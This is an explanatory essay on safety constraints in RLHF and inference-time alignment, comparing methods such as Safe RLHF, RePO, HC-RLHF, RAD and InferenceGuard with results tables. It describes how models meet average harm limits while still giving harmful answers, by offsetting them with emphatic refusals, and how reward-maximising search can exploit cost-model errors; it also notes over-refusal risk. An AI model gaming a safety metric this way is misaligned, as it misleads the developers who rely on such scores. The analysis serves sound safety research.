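Suppose 90% of prompts get responses with a harm score of −1 and the other 10% get responses with a score of +5. The average is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0 even though one prompt in ten gets a harmful answer.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and show that it happens in practice. When they trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, the average score on test prompts was −6.92, far below the limit, but 23% of responses still had a positive score. They also found that further training under the average limit did not improve the safety of a model that already met it, even though nearly half of that model's responses were unsafe.

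The scale of the score makes this worse. In the cost model of Dai and colleagues, a score of C corresponds to a predicted probability of harm of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ). Lowering a score from −10 to −20 therefore reduces the predicted probability by less than 0.005 percentage points, but it lowers the sum of the scores by 10, enough to offset two responses with scores of +5. A model can therefore offset harmful responses by making its refusals even more emphatic.

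Dai and colleagues intended the margin d to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only weakly. If no score is below −20, an average of −1 guarantees only that about 5% of responses are harmless. Those responses could all score −20, which would offset harmful scores just above 0 for the other 95%.

### A limit on every response

Peng and colleagues return to the original goal of a score of at most 0 for every response. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the part of the score above 0, so a very harmless response can't offset a harmful one. The constraint is then

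E[max(0, C(x, y))] = 0,

which has the same form as the limit on excess cost that Moghimi and Ávila Pires used for simulated cars.

In each training step, RePO separates the sampled responses by the sign of their harm score. All responses affect the helpfulness objective, and harmful ones also add a penalty with weight λ. This weight never decreases, and it rises with the average excess harm until it reaches a maximum that the developer sets. Peng and colleagues do not treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier, because a constraint this strict may not meet the conditions for a zero duality gap.

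They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference data, first for one goal and then for the other:

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
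| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO had the highest share of safe responses in every comparison, and it did not reduce the average helpfulness score of either model. On Llama3.2-3B, SACPO raised helpfulness more, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

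Even so, RePO did not reach its stated goal. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so it cannot rule out a harmful response. Peng and colleagues call finding a model that meets the limit on every response "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". The strict constraint seems more useful as a training signal than as a description of the finished model.

The gap between 96% and 72% may come partly from errors in the cost model, which RePO had trained against. GPT-4 was an independent judge, but it also judged a different selection of prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Peng and colleagues argue that the improvement is not overfitting because both judges gave consistent results. That is a fair defence of the ranking of the methods, but GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

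### Confidence in the average

A model can meet a limit on its training data and exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this statistical uncertainty with a method called HC-RLHF. If δ is the acceptable probability of failure and τ is the limit, the method requires

P(the returned model has an average harm score of at most τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

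The method sets aside part of the data for a final test. It trains the model on the rest under a stricter limit, which requires the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation to be at most τ. It then uses the test data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average score. If this bound is above τ, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to an earlier one.

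Here δ is the probability that the whole procedure returns a model whose average score is too high, not the share of harmful responses. In the example with scores of −1 and +5, the standard deviation is 1.8. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average is about −0.36, so the model passes easily even though 10% of its responses are harmful.

The general approach comes from Seldonian algorithms, which return a solution only if there is enough evidence that it meets the user's constraints. These constraints don't have to use an average of harm scores. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), for instance, gives the constraint "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". A test of that constraint would reject the model in the example.

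Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee in 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 10%. No trial returned a model above the limit. If the true failure rate were exactly 10%, 30 trials would all succeed about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. But every candidate model passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject a model above the limit. In a separate experiment with Llama3.2-3B, with only one trial at each of five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

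The extra caution did not appear to reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged the HC-RLHF version more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

A less obvious problem is that the limit may not correspond to a particular level of harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so this training does not tie a score of 0 to the boundary between harmless and harmful. A developer would have to calibrate the scores against labelled responses before a limit of 0 could mark that boundary.

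The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection, and leave these cases to future work.

### Limits on the worst responses

Developers can also focus training on the worst responses by using CVaR, the average score of a chosen worst fraction of responses. In the example, the overall average hides the bad responses, but CVaR is +5 for the worst tenth and stays above 0 for any fraction smaller than 60%.

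Work on language models has mostly used CVaR as an objective rather than a limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as maximising the average reward of the worst fraction of responses rather than of all responses. This raises the rewards of the worst responses but sets no minimum they must reach. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training did better than standard RLHF at reducing toxicity and changing the sentiment of text, but marginally raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model.

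Training on the worst responses needs many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a simple implementation discards every response outside the worst fraction. The paper's method samples low-reward responses more often, so training includes more of the rare failures.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a trained model's harm scores with that of a reference model. The trained model's scores have first-order stochastic dominance in the safe direction if, when each model's responses are sorted by harm, they are no higher than the reference model's at any rank. The trained model's average harm and its CVaR at every level are then no higher either.

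Exact dominance is difficult to enforce, so their method, RAD, requires a minimum total improvement κ:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) and Q_ref(q) are the scores at rank q in the two models, with q running from 0 to 1. This counts improvements but ignores ranks at which the trained model is worse. Suppose the reference model has the scores from the example, −1 for 90% of responses and +5 for the rest. A new model with scores of −3 and +8 has a total improvement of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. It would meet a requirement of κ = 1 although its harmful responses had become more harmful.

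RAD can also give some ranks more weight than others. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the new model in the example shows no improvement and fails the constraint. The weights therefore determine whether the constraint protects against the worst responses.

An advantage of comparing two models is that adding a constant to every harm score doesn't change the result. But a model can be less harmful than a harmful reference model and still be harmful. Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a benchmark outside the training distribution, while helpfulness remained competitive.

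### Tracking a harm budget during generation

A developer can also enforce a limit while the model generates text, without retraining it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost to this stage.

InferenceGuard aims for the stricter almost-sure limit. It first appeared in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues published in a journal in 2026. As in Sauté RL, the state includes the remaining budget, and running out of budget brings a large penalty. In the main experiments, the 2025 version of InferenceGuard searches for a response as follows:

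1. It samples 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. It gives a penalty to any continuation that has used up the harm budget. In one version, a small additional network also predicts whether the budget will last until the end.
3. If no continuation is acceptable, it samples once more and blocks the tokens that the failed attempts used in the same positions.
4. It keeps the best quarter and continues from there.

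The researchers tested it on prompts from a safety dataset with a budget of 10. Beaver-v3 is the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. For comparison, "best of 500" generates 500 full answers and picks one, and beam search extends several partial answers at once:

| Model | Search method | Reward | Average cost | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
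| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500, fixed penalty on cost | 5.51 | −1.44 | 54.01% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500, budget tracking | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.74% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, budget tracking | 8.69 | 0.55 | 61.79% | 82 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with extra network | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | None | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-v3 | Beam search, budget tracking | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.36% | 39 |
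| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard with extra network | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

Averages also hide over-budget answers in the two best-of-500 rows, where a fixed penalty gave the lower average cost but budget tracking kept more answers within budget.

### What "almost surely" covers

Like the proof for Sauté RL, the proof for InferenceGuard relies on an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. It applies to an exact solution, but the algorithm searches a limited number of samples. With Alpaca-7B, about 9% of answers still exceeded the budget. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not establish how many samples are necessary. If only one in 1,000 answers to a prompt is acceptable, 128 independent samples will all be unacceptable 88% of the time. When the second attempt at a step also fails, the algorithm continues with the samples it has. Returning a fixed refusal instead would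 be safer, if the cost model scores the refusal as acceptable.

Even an exact solution would be safe only according to the cost model, and Ji and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to it. How much this matters depends on the model's errors. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or harmful. Suppose that half of the candidate answers are harmful and that a cost model classifies 86% of each kind correctly. If the search returns a random answer from those the model approves, 14% of the returned answers will be harmful, even though all of them pass the check.

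Choosing the approved answer with the highest reward may increase this share, as with the unsafe shortcut that a classifier wrongly approves. For example, when a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed harmful answer can score higher on helpfulness than a refusal. Dai and colleagues use such a case to explain why they separate the two scores.

InferenceGuard's own tests cannot detect this, because the same cost model guides the search and scores the results. The 100% for Beaver-v3 therefore shows that the search works, but not how many answers a person would consider harmful. Human labels are also imperfect, since Dai and colleagues' annotators had an agreement rate of only 66.53% on safety.

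The guarantees also may not cover deliberate attacks. Ji and colleagues believe their method could extend to jailbreaks, which are prompts that users design to get around a model's safety training, but they leave open whether the guarantee would still hold. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model responds. A check that does not rely on the cost model used in training could catch some of its errors.

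### Helpfulness and computing time

InferenceGuard's loss in helpfulness depends on the starting model. On Alpaca-7B, its reward was 1.88 points below that of beam search with the same budget rule, but it kept 91% of answers within budget instead of 62%. On Beaver-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer, the difference in reward was only 0.04 points. The bigger drawback was speed, since answers took 39 to 71 seconds instead of about one.

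InferenceGuard's reward was higher than that of either model without a search, but this does not mean that a safety limit makes a model more helpful, because the search selects answers using the same reward model that later scores them. RePO's helpfulness scores have a similar weakness.

A low harm score can also come from a useless answer. On Beaver-v3, a method that used the cost model to help choose each token kept 98.4% of answers within budget, but its average reward was 0.01 and its sample answers were barely coherent fragments.

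Most of the prompts in these experiments came from safety datasets, where refusing is often the right response. The small losses in helpfulness are therefore weak evidence of how often a stricter limit would make a model refuse a harmless request.
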